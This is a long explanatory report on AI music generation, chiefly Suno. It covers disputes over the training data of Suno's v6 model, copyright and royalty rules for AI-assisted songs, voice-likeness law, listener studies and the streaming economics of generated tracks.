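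Suno hasn't published a list of the licensed recordings, and it isn't clear that each artist agreed to the training. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, a Reuters report, describes v6 as drawing on the licensed music of "participating artists", which suggests they had a choice. But Shulman's comments about opting in and getting paid referred to products built around individual artists, which Suno is still developing, and he gave no rate. An artist on a partner's roster could have music in v6 now and receive money from an opt-in product only later, or never. Any payment to the artist for the training itself depends on how the label divides its licence income, which is the subject of the musicians' union's lawsuit.

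Universal and Sony dispute that v6 is free of their music. Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports their claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed recordings. Begeek gives a similar account and adds Suno's reply that it had used licensed content, its users' creations and its own work.

The songs people made with Suno before September came from models that had learned from the labels' recordings. If Suno trained v6 on these "users' creations," the new model would have learned from the recordings indirectly, through imitations, even if it never processed an original.

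Suno gave Music Business Worldwide a narrower description of the user data, saying it records which version of a song people preferred and doesn't include audio they uploaded. That should reassure songwriters who have put their work tapes into the service. It doesn't fully answer the labels, because it doesn't rule out the use of songs that Suno generated. The usual ways of training on preferences also require the software to process both the version a person chose and the one they rejected, and the older models had made both. Whether that counts as using the labels' music is a new legal question. Training this way is much further from copying a record than downloading one from YouTube is, and the labels will find it harder to prove.

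Sceptics also doubt the company's motives. In *Guilt-free AI?*, McEvoy (2026) describes how music AI companies have suddenly taken to words such as ethics, responsibility and transparency, and finds Suno's change of tone the most striking because critics had long treated it as the industry's worst offender. Suno has signed licences, retired the old models, capped downloads and committed to watermarking its audio so that others can identify it. But it did most of this while the largest record company in the world was suing it, and the licences do not benefit musicians whose songs trained the earlier models but who are outside the partner companies.

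Brody said the partnerships were meant to create new products with the industry, and that it was wrong to see them as a way of acquiring training data. He may well mean it, but the remark also suits Suno's position in court, where the company still maintains that it never needed permission to train on anyone's recordings.

Outsiders can't check these statements about v6 without seeing the training data. The labels got that access for the older models only after suing. They may get it for v6 too, but if Saylor grants the pause Suno requested, they will have to wait until he rules on fair use.

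## Who owns the song, and the voice, that comes out?

If Bridges wrote the words and melody of his song and Suno supplied the rest, he owns the composition but probably very little of the recording. Someone who typed a one-line prompt and kept the result has no US copyright in any of it. Suno's terms let paying users sell both kinds of song, whether or not they own the copyright.

The fullest guide to the copyright question is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). The Office's view matters early in any dispute, even though it isn't a court ruling, because American owners normally have to apply to the Office for registration before they can sue. The report's basic rule is that copyright covers a human author's expression if people can still perceive it in the output, but doesn't cover what the machine generated.

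### Layer by layer

| Layer | Copyright if a person writes and sings a demo and Suno does the rest | Copyright if a person types one line |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes | No |
| Melody | Yes, wherever the writer's tune survives | No |
| Arrangement | No, apart from parts already on the demo | No |
| Generated vocal | Probably not | No |
| Finished recording | Little or none, unless the person edits or adds to it | No |

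According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *A.I., Art, and Copyright* (2025), copyright protection starts when an artist fixes a song in a tangible form, such as an audio file. A work tape on a phone therefore protects the words, the melody and the writer's own rough performance before Suno is involved, and uploading the tape to Suno doesn't end that protection.

The closest precedent for an uploaded demo is a picture by the artist Kris Kashtanova, who drew a mask with roses, gave the drawing to an image generator and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. In March 2023 the Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing that viewers could still make out. Kashtanova made no claim to the realistic lips, rosebuds and lighting. In a song, the words and tune correspond to the drawing, and the drums and steel guitar to the lighting.

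Another applicant had an app repaint his own photograph in the style of Van Gogh's "The Starry Night", but the Office's Review Board refused to register the image because he had too little control over the result. A Suno cover also keeps a person's work and changes its style, so this case is uncomfortably close to Bridges's. A songwriter can avoid the problem by registering the words and melody as a composition and making no claim to the generated recording. Keeping the work tape also helps. If Suno rewrote part of the chorus, the writer has no copyright in the new notes, and the tape shows which notes were there first.

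The model generates the arrangement, and typing "pedal steel, brushed drums" doesn't give the songwriter ownership of it. When human session players invent such parts, whoever pays for the session can acquire the rights by contract. The Copyright Office points out that an AI system can't enter into a contract and isn't an author, so it has no rights to transfer.

The vocal is harder to judge, because the Office has registered a recording with an AI-altered voice. The country singer Randy Travis has limited speech after a stroke, so James Dupré sang the vocal for Travis's song "Where That Came From". Software trained on Travis's old recordings then changed Dupré's voice into Travis's while keeping Dupré's phrasing and dynamics. The Office treated the software as a tool because people had made the expressive choices.

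A writer whose phrasing Suno carried over could try the same argument. But Suno's Cover feature offers to keep the melody, not the phrasing. If a man's mumbled work tape comes back as a woman's soaring performance, the model has made nearly all the choices a singer would make. Suno's Voices feature does roughly the reverse of what Travis's team did, since it puts the user's own voice on a performance the model generated. So even a vocal that sounded exactly like Bridges might have no human author.

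Editing can strengthen the writer's copyright claim. According to Reed Smith, the Copyright Office accepts that creatively selecting and arranging AI material can earn protection for the whole work, but not for the AI material alone. The part-time musician in RealClearBooks, who combined two Suno versions and replaced the singer, has a good claim to the new vocal and a plausible one to the way the pieces are combined. Picking the better of two versions isn't enough for protection.

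For most demos, the missing copyright in the recording hardly matters. Anyone who copied Bridges's whole track would also copy his words and melody, and he could sue over those. Joe Nichols recorded his own version of "Say La V" after hearing the Suno demo, and the human performances on it gave it ordinary copyright protection. The missing copyright matters more to someone who releases Suno's own recording, as Jack Tempchin did. A producer could probably sample eight bars of generated guitar from such a record without permission, as long as the sample included none of the writer's words or melody.

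### Why a prompt isn't enough

Universal Music told the U.S. Copyright Office that a person who prompts a song generator is no more the song's author than someone who asks a musician friend to "write me a pretty love song in a major key". Universal was suing Suno at the time, but the Office reached much the same conclusion from older cases about commissioned work. In one, the court held that a charity that gave a sculptor detailed suggestions was not a co-author, because the suggestions were only ideas. In another, a man who closely directed the printing of some maps was their author, because the printer only carried out his instructions mechanically. The Office thinks today's generators have much more freedom than the printer did.

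To illustrate this, its staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image included the cat, but it lacked the detailed wood they had requested and showed a human hand holding the newspaper. A song prompt like "sad country song about a truck" leaves even more open, because it doesn't specify any notes.

In the Office's view, revising a prompt doesn't make the user an author, because each revision is only another roll of the dice and copyright rewards originality, not effort. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, at least about detailed prompts. They argued that a person should count as the author if their instructions are specific enough for the output to reflect their own conception. Other commenters mentioned Jackson Pollock, who couldn't control exactly where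 his paint landed. The Office replied that Pollock still chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself.

The professors' argument is stronger for pictures than for music. A writer can specify in a sentence where a cat should sit, but can't specify a melody without naming notes. Udio tells its users that the same text describes an infinite number of possible tracks.

The Office said it could change its position if users gained more control. The finer editing in Suno's version 6 gives them some more control, but users still only describe each change, and the model determines how it is sung.

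The courts have settled only the case where a person contributes nothing. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said a computer had created autonomously. In 2023, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal judge in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". An appeals court agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The ruling doesn't determine how much a person has to contribute. Allen v. Perlmutter, filed in Colorado in 2024, is a better test of that, because the artist says he used at least 624 prompts.

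People can still register works that are partly AI-generated. The Copyright Office had registered more than a thousand by spring 2025. Applicants have to disclose any AI material that is more than trivial and describe what the human author did. Someone applying to register a Suno recording would therefore have to say that Suno made most of it.

The answer may differ in other countries. British law grants copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the "arrangements" for it, in the sense of organising its creation rather than arranging the music. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* suggests that this could favour Suno's users in Britain, but nobody has tested the rule on AI music.

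### What Suno's terms add

Suno's terms can settle ownership between Suno and its users, but they don't bind anyone else. Under the terms in force since 3 September 2026, as archived by the site ConductAtlas, Suno assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any output that Suno owns. If nobody has copyright in a generated guitar solo, Suno has none to assign, and it doesn't promise that any exists.

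PCAM's *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform* calls the assignment "legally meaningless in practice". That is a slight overstatement, because the clause should at least stop Suno from claiming the song later, though it doesn't stop a stranger from copying it.

Suno hasn't always been consistent about who owns the songs. Before the new terms, it assured subscribers on a help page, *Who owns my songs after I cancel my subscription?*, that they would remain the owners of their songs. Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* reports that, after its deal with Warner, Suno also published wording under which subscribers "generally are not considered the owner". The later wording better describes US copyright in a fully generated song, but it understates the rights of someone who wrote the words and melody.

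Suno's *Rights & Ownership* limits free users to non-commercial use, and subscribing later doesn't by default give them commercial rights to songs they've already made. If Bridges made his song on the free plan, playing it on a podcast with seven sponsors was arguably a commercial use, though Suno had little reason to object to the publicity. Users keep ownership of lyrics they wrote themselves on every plan.

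Music Business Worldwide points out that even paying subscribers can't release, sell or license a song until they have used one of their monthly downloads on it. Suno counts a song and all its stems as one download, and downloading the same song again doesn't use another. Subscribers keep the commercial rights to a song downloaded this way after their subscription ends.

Suno now bars users from getting around the download cap by recording a song as it plays or ripping the stream. Suno has itself been accused of stream-ripping. Remixes of other users' songs are non-commercial on every plan, even if the subscriber uses a download on them.

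By late November Suno was also selling a third paid plan, Platinum, with 120 downloads for $120 a month, four times the Premier price. Terms.Law notes that Suno advertises commercial rights for Platinum, but that the assignment clause names only Pro and Premier. It is probably worth asking Suno whether the clause also covers Platinum.

Most of the legal risk stays with the user. Terms.Law found no promise from Suno to cover a subscriber's costs if someone claims that a generated song copies theirs, and the Munich case showed that Suno's earlier models could reproduce other people's melodies. Suno also limits its total liability to what the user has paid in the last six months or $100, whichever is greater. A Pro subscriber paying $10 a month would have paid $60, so the limit would be $100, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawyer's time. Two users could also get nearly the same song, according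 to an earlier version of Suno's terms quoted by Neon Music.

In return, users give Suno a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use, modify and make new works from what they upload, according to a clause archived by ConductAtlas. The licence also covers training AI models. Suno says it didn't use uploaded audio for version 6, but the terms would let it use uploads to train a later model without paying anyone.

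This is awkward in Nashville, where a song may have three writers and a publisher. Suno requires users to get a co-writer's permission before using that person's lyrics. A staff writer may also have already signed the composition over to a publisher, in which case the writer can't grant a permanent licence to it. A publisher who encourages writers to use Suno has presumably accepted this, but a co-writer's publisher may not have.

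### Registering the song for royalties

Songwriters earn much of their income through collecting societies, chiefly ASCAP and BMI in the US and SOCAN in Canada. These societies license public performances of compositions, for example on radio and streaming services, and pay the writers and publishers. In October 2025, the three societies announced in a joint statement that they would accept compositions that combine AI-generated musical content with human authorship, but would still refuse those made entirely with AI (BMI, 2025).

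MusicRow (2025), a Nashville trade publication, quotes ASCAP's chief executive, Elizabeth Matthews, as calling AI a potentially powerful tool for members if "technology companies play fair". Accepting some songs that involve AI makes practical sense for societies like ASCAP. If they rejected all of them, they would lose a growing part of their repertoire, or their members would stop disclosing that they had used AI.

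A song made as Bridges described should qualify easily. The societies handle compositions, so if a person wrote all the words and melody, using a synthetic band may not make the composition even partly AI-generated. *Songwriting 2.0*, published by Loyola Law School's entertainment law review, however, would classify a song made with Logic Pro's AI "session players" as partly AI-generated. The writer can register the song either way.

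Cases where Suno wrote part of the song are harder. The societies' definition sets no minimum human share, so a person who wrote only the lyrics should qualify, and on paper a person who wrote one good line might too. *Songwriting 2.0* also notes that neither the societies nor the Copyright Office has addressed derivative works, meaning new works based on existing ones. That could matter if Suno's part turned out to come from someone else's song.

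Streaming a song also generates a separate royalty for copying the composition, which the Mechanical Licensing Collective pays out in the US. The U.S. Copyright Office told the collective in 2023 that works without human authorship aren't eligible for the licence behind those payments. A fully generated song can still be streamed, but its maker has no right to either kind of songwriting royalty.

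### Who owns a voice?

In October 2026, Vince Gill's main worry was his voice, which he can't register. "That's all I have that's mine, is the sound of my voice," he said in the podcast interview reported by Gawley. It didn't seem fair to him that someone could take it and create things with it. He also scorned people who boast about songs that a machine wrote, recorded and sang. That criticism doesn't really fit someone who wrote the words and melody, but a copied voice would be just as much of a problem for Gill if a person had written the song.

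Copyright won't help him much, since it doesn't stop anyone from imitating his recordings. Singers have to rely mainly on state laws about a person's name, likeness and voice. Bette Midler won an important case in California in 1988, after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. The court agreed that nobody can copyright a voice, but held that the advertisers had taken something that belonged to her.

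Tennessee has one of the strongest of these laws. The ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) took effect in July 2024 and added voices to the protections in a 1984 law. It covers both real and simulated voices if listeners can readily identify the person. Anyone who knowingly makes such a voice available to the public without permission can be sued, as can anyone who supplies software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised copies. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist signed exclusively to it. The act exempts uses such as news and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

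Releasing a song in a copied Vince Gill voice would be an obvious violation. The software provision probably doesn't cover Suno, because most people use it to make songs that don't copy any particular singer. It is less clear how the act applies to the demos that writers pitched to Luke Bryan in an imitation of his voice. A file sent privately to Bryan isn't available to the public in any ordinary sense, and he is the person whose permission the writers would need. But a demo can pass through many hands in Nashville, and a leak would make it public.

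Protection is uneven elsewhere in the country, and the U.S. Copyright Office calls the state laws a "patchwork". It has called for a federal right that would protect everyone, not only celebrities. One of its examples is a 2023 song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd and drew more than 15 million social media views and 600,000 listens on Spotify. According to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, the Office wanted the federal right to be a minimum, so that states could still offer more.

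The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES bill, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025. It would let people control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, and require online platforms to remove unauthorised copies when notified. The bill had apparently not become law by late 2026. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

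Suno users may create a voice model only of their own voice. Suno can delete a model if it decides that the voice isn't the user's, according to the terms archived by ConductAtlas in May. Users also license Suno to use the voice and likeness in their uploads. Suno may share songs made with a voice model, but not the model itself.

These rules would forbid a songwriter from building a model of Luke Bryan's voice on Suno. They don't clearly forbid uploading a friend's sung demo to make a cover, because that doesn't create a voice model. They also don't apply to copies made with other software, which may be where Bryan's demos came from.

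Suno itself got into trouble over consent when it posted an advertisement on 30 August 2026 showing the R&B singer Mary J. Blige in a studio while a producer demonstrated the software. ROMBO Magazine's *Suno Pulls Mary J. Blige Ad After Learning She Never Authorized It* (2026) describes the producer building a track called "Pretty Flowers", clearly modelled on her classic sound, while Blige suggests strings and a beat. Many fans took the advertisement as an endorsement.

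Suno withdrew the advertisement within days. It said it had made a deal with someone who claimed to be Blige's official representative, and that it ended the campaign when it learned that this was untrue and that she was uncomfortable. According to STAR 94.1's *Suno Pulls Controversial Ad With Mary J. Blige Amid Backlash* (2026), the editing had made her responses look like approval. Her team declined to comment further, and Suno didn't explain in its statement how she came to be in the studio with its producer.

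## Does a song made this way hold as much value?

Most listeners can't reliably pick out a generated song, and learning that AI made it seems to lower their enjoyment slightly, if at all. But real listeners rarely play fully generated songs, so most of these songs earn next to nothing. A demo made with Suno can be worth as much as any other demo, because its purpose is to get somebody to record the song.

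When Von asked Bridges whether such a song holds "as much value", he could have meant how much people enjoy it, what it earns or what it means to the person who made it. He could also have meant that a song is worth more if somebody worked hard on it or lived through what it describes. Most of the evidence on these questions concerns fully generated music, so it applies only partly to a song with words and melody by Bridges.

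### Can people hear the difference?

The best-known figure comes from an October 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, which asked 9,000 people in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide which were fully AI-generated. According to Deezer (2025), 97% failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock tracks, two made with AI software and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

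The 97% figure is less informative than it sounds. If passing meant getting all three tracks right, someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of participants passed, so these clips probably misled people, and three other clips could have given a very different result.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*, using songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit. Each of 308 listeners heard four pairs of songs, and each pair had one Suno song and one song by an independent artist. When listeners picked one song from a randomly matched pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. Similar pairs are probably easier because the listener can compare a rock singer with another rock singer rather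 than with a synthesizer.

Listeners who explained their choices talked mostly about the voices. People who had played an instrument for over ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. But listeners picked a single song as AI in only 57% of their answers. The rest of the time, they wrongly said that both songs or neither were AI, or said they couldn't tell.

All the Suno songs dated from February 2025 or earlier, more than a year before version 5.5, so newer songs may be harder to spot. The collection they came from included some AI-assisted songs, whose makers had written their own lyrics or uploaded their own audio. The main results don't separate these from the rest.

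*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how listeners respond to AI music. One study compared human, fully generated and co-created tracks, and its 57 participants found the co-created ones particularly hard to identify. The study was small and its tracks weren't closely matched, but it is the closest of these tests to what Bridges played for Von.

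### Why that doesn't make them equal

People may care where a song came from even if a blind test shows they can't hear the difference. Similarly, a family might want their grandfather's watch back even if they couldn't tell it from a good replica.

People who can't identify the source of a song may still prefer one source to another. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) reports a study in which 71 music students heard 18 short melodies. A composer wrote six, a model trained on the composer's work generated six, and the composer revised the model's output for the other six. The students correctly identified 45% of the human melodies, 37% of the collaborative ones and 31% of the AI ones, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Yet they gave the human melodies an average rating of 4.25 out of 7, the collaborative ones 4.01 and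 the AI ones 3.82.

That ranking is weak evidence about Suno, because the generator was a small model built from only 16 vocal works. In addition, the machine wrote the tune and a person improved it, whereas Bridges talked about giving the machine his own tune.

Liking a song may also depend on a mistaken belief about who made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found this pattern in an online test of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. They compared how each of 9,152 people judged their favourite with how that person judged the other pictures and how others judged the same picture. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and many of them believed a human had made it.

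There is a hint of the same thing in music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred a calm AI-generated piece thought that a person had composed it, but so did about three-quarters of all participants, which makes the figure less striking. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether people enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, or believe a person made it because they love it.

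### Does an AI label spoil the song?

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, tested the effect of a label by playing the same music to different people and changing only what they said about it. They used 178 listeners and 76 instrumental tracks, half from Suno and half from Stable Audio, another generator. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. The first group rated it 2.88 out of 5 on average, and the second rated it 3.18.

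After the researchers adjusted for each person's attitude to AI, personality and musical background, the estimated gap fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The range of uncertainty includes both no gap and a gap larger than the original estimate. The choice of generator mattered more than the label, because listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's.

The best evidence that an AI label may have little effect comes from *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 400 people in the US and UK descriptions of either a human musician or an AI model, then played them songs supposedly by that musician or model. When the description was neutral, people liked the songs about four points out of 100 less if they were attributed to AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The label also didn't significantly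 change how moved or connected people felt. Describing the musician or model as having done something immoral had a clearer effect, lowering liking by about eight points for a human musician.

These songs are closer to Bridges's than most of the music in such experiments. People wrote them, Norwegian singers recorded the vocals, and software then changed the voices. The listeners couldn't understand the Norwegian lyrics, though, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to a song about heartbreak if they understood every word and believed a machine had written it.

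Other studies have found different results. In one that He and Sun describe, 120 people rated identical piano recordings lower when they believed an AI was playing. In another, with 64 people, AI-generated pop songs got higher ratings for positive emotion when they were labeled as AI. A series of five experiments found a bias against supposed AI composers mainly in classical music, with little or none in some electronic music. The bias seems to depend heavily on what people expect from a genre.

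What people say they will do also doesn't reliably predict how they will react. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 40% of people who use streaming services said they would skip fully generated music without listening. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, claims that listeners in the survey became much less willing to engage with a track once they learned that it was AI, but Deezer's published results don't show that. In experiments that He and Sun reviewed, people's resistance to AI songs weakened after they heard some, though they remained reluctant to support the music.

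In the second Deezer and Ipsos survey, 54% of people thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with AI and little human involvement, but 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Bridges could call what Suno did for him production, but respondents may have imagined software that balances the drums, rather than a synthetic band and singer. Even people who accept AI-assisted music generally want to know about it, since 80% wanted labels on both AI-assisted tracks and those made with little human involvement.

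### What generated songs earn

Deezer publishes the most detailed count of AI-generated songs of any streaming service. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) has the latest figures. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) has the April figures, taken from Music Business Worldwide.

| Published | Fully generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks | Share of all streams | Share of those streams that were fraudulent |
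|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | No figure here | No figure here |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% in 2025 |

A fraudulent stream is usually a play by software rather than a person. Streaming services share much of their income according to plays, so faking plays can take money from other artists. Music generators make this easier because they can produce thousands of songs, and a few plays on each attract less suspicion than millions on one unknown song.

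If the highest 2025 fraud rate still applied, genuine plays of fully generated songs would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. These songs make up about half of the new songs Deezer receives on a busy day, so the average one has a tiny audience. This is partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and they may do better on services that don't. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, which gives it a reason to publicise how many generated songs it receives, though less obviously a reason to say that so few people listen to them.

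Many people who hear generated songs don't realise it. According to Wendel's survey report, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully generated music in their playlists. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. One track in a large library accounts for little listening, but the figure suggests these songs reach far more people than their share of streams implies.

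A demo normally never reaches a streaming service, so it earns money differently. When Joe Nichols released "Say La V", its three writers could collect songwriting royalties on his recording just as they would if a band had played on the demo. A Suno demo therefore holds as much value as a band demo if it gets as many songs recorded. Nobody appears to have measured whether it does, though publishers who have grown wary of AI could make a Suno demo worth less than a plain work tape.

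### Number one with 3,000 sales

AI-generated acts have also reached the charts. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart ranks songs by paid US downloads over one week. It doesn't count streaming or radio, where most people now hear country music, so very few sales can put a song at the top. Press reports put the total for "Walk My Walk" at about 3,000.

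At $1.29 each, 3,000 downloads would bring in $3,870 before the shop and the distributor took their shares, well under half of what Bridges said a studio session costs. A few thousand purchases don't show that country fans in general have accepted AI singers. Billboard's main country chart, Hot Country Songs, also counts streams and airplay and is much harder to top.

Xania Monet, an AI singer who topped the equivalent chart for R&B sales in 2025, is a different case. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno for the music, so these songs are AI-assisted. Record companies reportedly bid up to $3 million to sign the act, which suggests that some of them expected the songs to make real money. The Velvet Sundown, which describes itself as a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025,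 according to Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*

These successes bothered many listeners and musicians, as DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reported. In the 2025 Deezer survey, 52% of people wanted fully generated songs kept off the main charts, and the share rose to 60% a year later.

### How streaming services treat them

Deezer began labelling fully generated music in June 2025 and has tagged more than 14 million albums. It plans to let users hide such music from their search results by the end of 2026. It also deletes fully generated tracks if people have tried to profit from them with fake plays or if nobody has played them for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

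Deezer withholds royalties for fake plays but still pays for genuine plays of generated songs. In the 2025 survey, 69% of respondents thought fully generated music should earn less than human-made music.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous year. This rule excludes a great many songs by people as well as generated ones. In September 2025, Spotify announced support for credits that let artists disclose whether AI supplied the vocals, the instruments or some of the production. These credits suit AI-assisted songs better than a single AI label, but they rely on artists telling the truth.

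Automatic labels could treat someone like Bridges unfairly. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deezer's detector looks for regular peaks in the sound's frequencies, which generators leave behind when they turn their internal codes into audio. Those peaks can show that a machine produced the sound, but not who wrote the words and melody. If Bridges released a Suno cover of his own demo, Deezer might well tag it as fully generated and stop recommending it. Jack Tempchin's Suno album faces the same risk, but a human re-recording of either work would not.

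Suno itself has tried to reduce the flood of songs. In August 2026 it announced download limits, watermarks and fingerprinting, which TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'* interprets as a sign that even AI companies now see the drawbacks of unlimited creation. But people can still generate far more songs than they can download, so the aim seems to be to reduce how many songs they release rather than how many they make.

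The download limits should make mass uploading harder. Downloading 1,000 songs in a month would take 50 Pro accounts and cost $500, although Premier subscribers can still download without limit through Studio. The limits would do much less to reduce uploads from ordinary users. Two million subscribers with 20 downloads each could release 40 million songs a month, far more than the 2.7 million or so fully generated songs Deezer receives from all generators combined.

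### What it is worth to the person who made it

A song that earns nothing can still matter a great deal to its maker. In Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026), Jeff Kaiser describes keeping lyrics in a notebook for almost thirty years. He couldn't play an instrument, had nobody to give the words to, and heard only fragments of melody in his head. He pasted one set of lyrics into Suno, asked for a slow country song with a male singer and an acoustic guitar, and heard the result about a minute later. "Exhilarating is the only word I have for it," he writes. He has since made 26 songs and says the feeling hasn't worn off.

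The first result didn't satisfy him, so he spent most of an afternoon generating more until he had a version he wanted to play over and over. His next two songs took dozens of attempts. He spent nine months asking chatbots to help him describe the sounds he wanted, then found a seven-page guide to writing prompts for Suno. For "She Came Out of the Blue" he specified a weathered baritone, brushed percussion and no organ, and got what he wanted on the first attempt.

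Kaiser's songs are AI-assisted because he wrote the words, but Suno did much more for him than it would for a songwriter with a finished work tape, since he chose among melodies instead of writing them. He also wrote his essay as an enthusiast with songs to promote, and someone who tried Suno once and felt nothing would be unlikely to write one. Still, he is the best judge of what his songs mean to him, and without Suno they would probably have stayed in the notebook.

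His experience partly supports a notorious remark by Suno's Mikey Shulman, who said on a podcast in January 2025 that "it's not really enjoyable to make music now". Shulman reasoned that getting good at an instrument or production software takes a lot of time and practice, and that most people don't enjoy most of that time. A year and a half later, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *'It's not really enjoyable to make music now'*, still called the remark a faux pas with serious ramifications.

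Many musicians replied that they enjoy the work Shulman was describing. Bridges's own history supports their view. The tapes of his 1970s jam sessions went unreleased for decades, so the playing itself must have been much of the reward. The producer A.B. Eastwood, who disliked the idea of using Suno in the middle of writing, also seems to value working the song out for himself.

Shulman has a point about beginners, many of whom give up an instrument before they can play anything they like, but he was wrong to generalise from them to musicians. His claim was also odd, since he has argued elsewhere that people use Suno because making a song is entertainment in itself. The afternoons Kaiser spent trying, failing and slowly getting better could fairly be called practice.

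### Do effort and experience matter?

Von may have had a simpler worry, that a song that costs nothing and takes a minute to make can't be worth as much as one somebody struggled over. Chen and colleagues summarise research suggesting that many people think this way. These people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a particular maker, and the sense that the maker had a mind and feelings. *Dream machine* goes further, arguing that "meaning, for human audiences, requires a knowable human source".

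Effort alone is a poor measure of a song. Some of Kaiser's songs took dozens of attempts and "She Came Out of the Blue" took one, but that doesn't make it the worst of them. Human songwriters also sometimes come up with a good idea in ten minutes or spend a year on a bad one. Listeners may admire hard work when they know about it, but they usually don't know how long a song took.

Lived experience is a better reason to care. When a songwriter sings about a divorce, listeners may take the song partly as testimony, as they would a friend's account. A fully generated song draws on what thousands of people have written and sung, which fits Bridges's word "amalgamation", but nobody is telling the listener about their own divorce.

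The best objection is that listeners supply much of the meaning themselves. A couple can choose a song for their wedding without knowing who wrote it or why, and from then on the song is about them. Nashville's system of pitching songs depends on something similar, because the singer often hasn't lived through the events in the lyrics but the audience is moved anyway.

Wu and Holmes tested how much of this depends on believing that a person composed the music. They played short instrumental pieces to 300 people, half composed by people and half by AI, and labelled them "Human" or "AI" regardless of their actual origin. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. They also rated the experience slightly more engaging with the human label, at 3.42 out of 6 compared with 3.23. Whether a person or AI had actually composed the music made no significant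 difference.

Listeners' beliefs about the composer matter, but they still imagined a story half the time when they thought a machine had composed the piece. That counts against the claim that meaning requires a known human source. But a one-minute piano clip can't show whether someone would keep returning to a generated song for twenty years, and He and Sun found too little research on that kind of attachment to say.

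The argument from experience is much weaker against a song made the way Bridges described. If he wrote the words and melody, listeners can still find in them what he has lived through. The song lacks a human performance, in which a singer's voice might crack on a line because of what it means. That may matter more in country music, which relies heavily on sincerity, than in dance music. None of these experiments used country songs, but Stammer and colleagues cite earlier research that found a bias against AI composers among Irish folk musicians, who also care a lot about tradition and authenticity.
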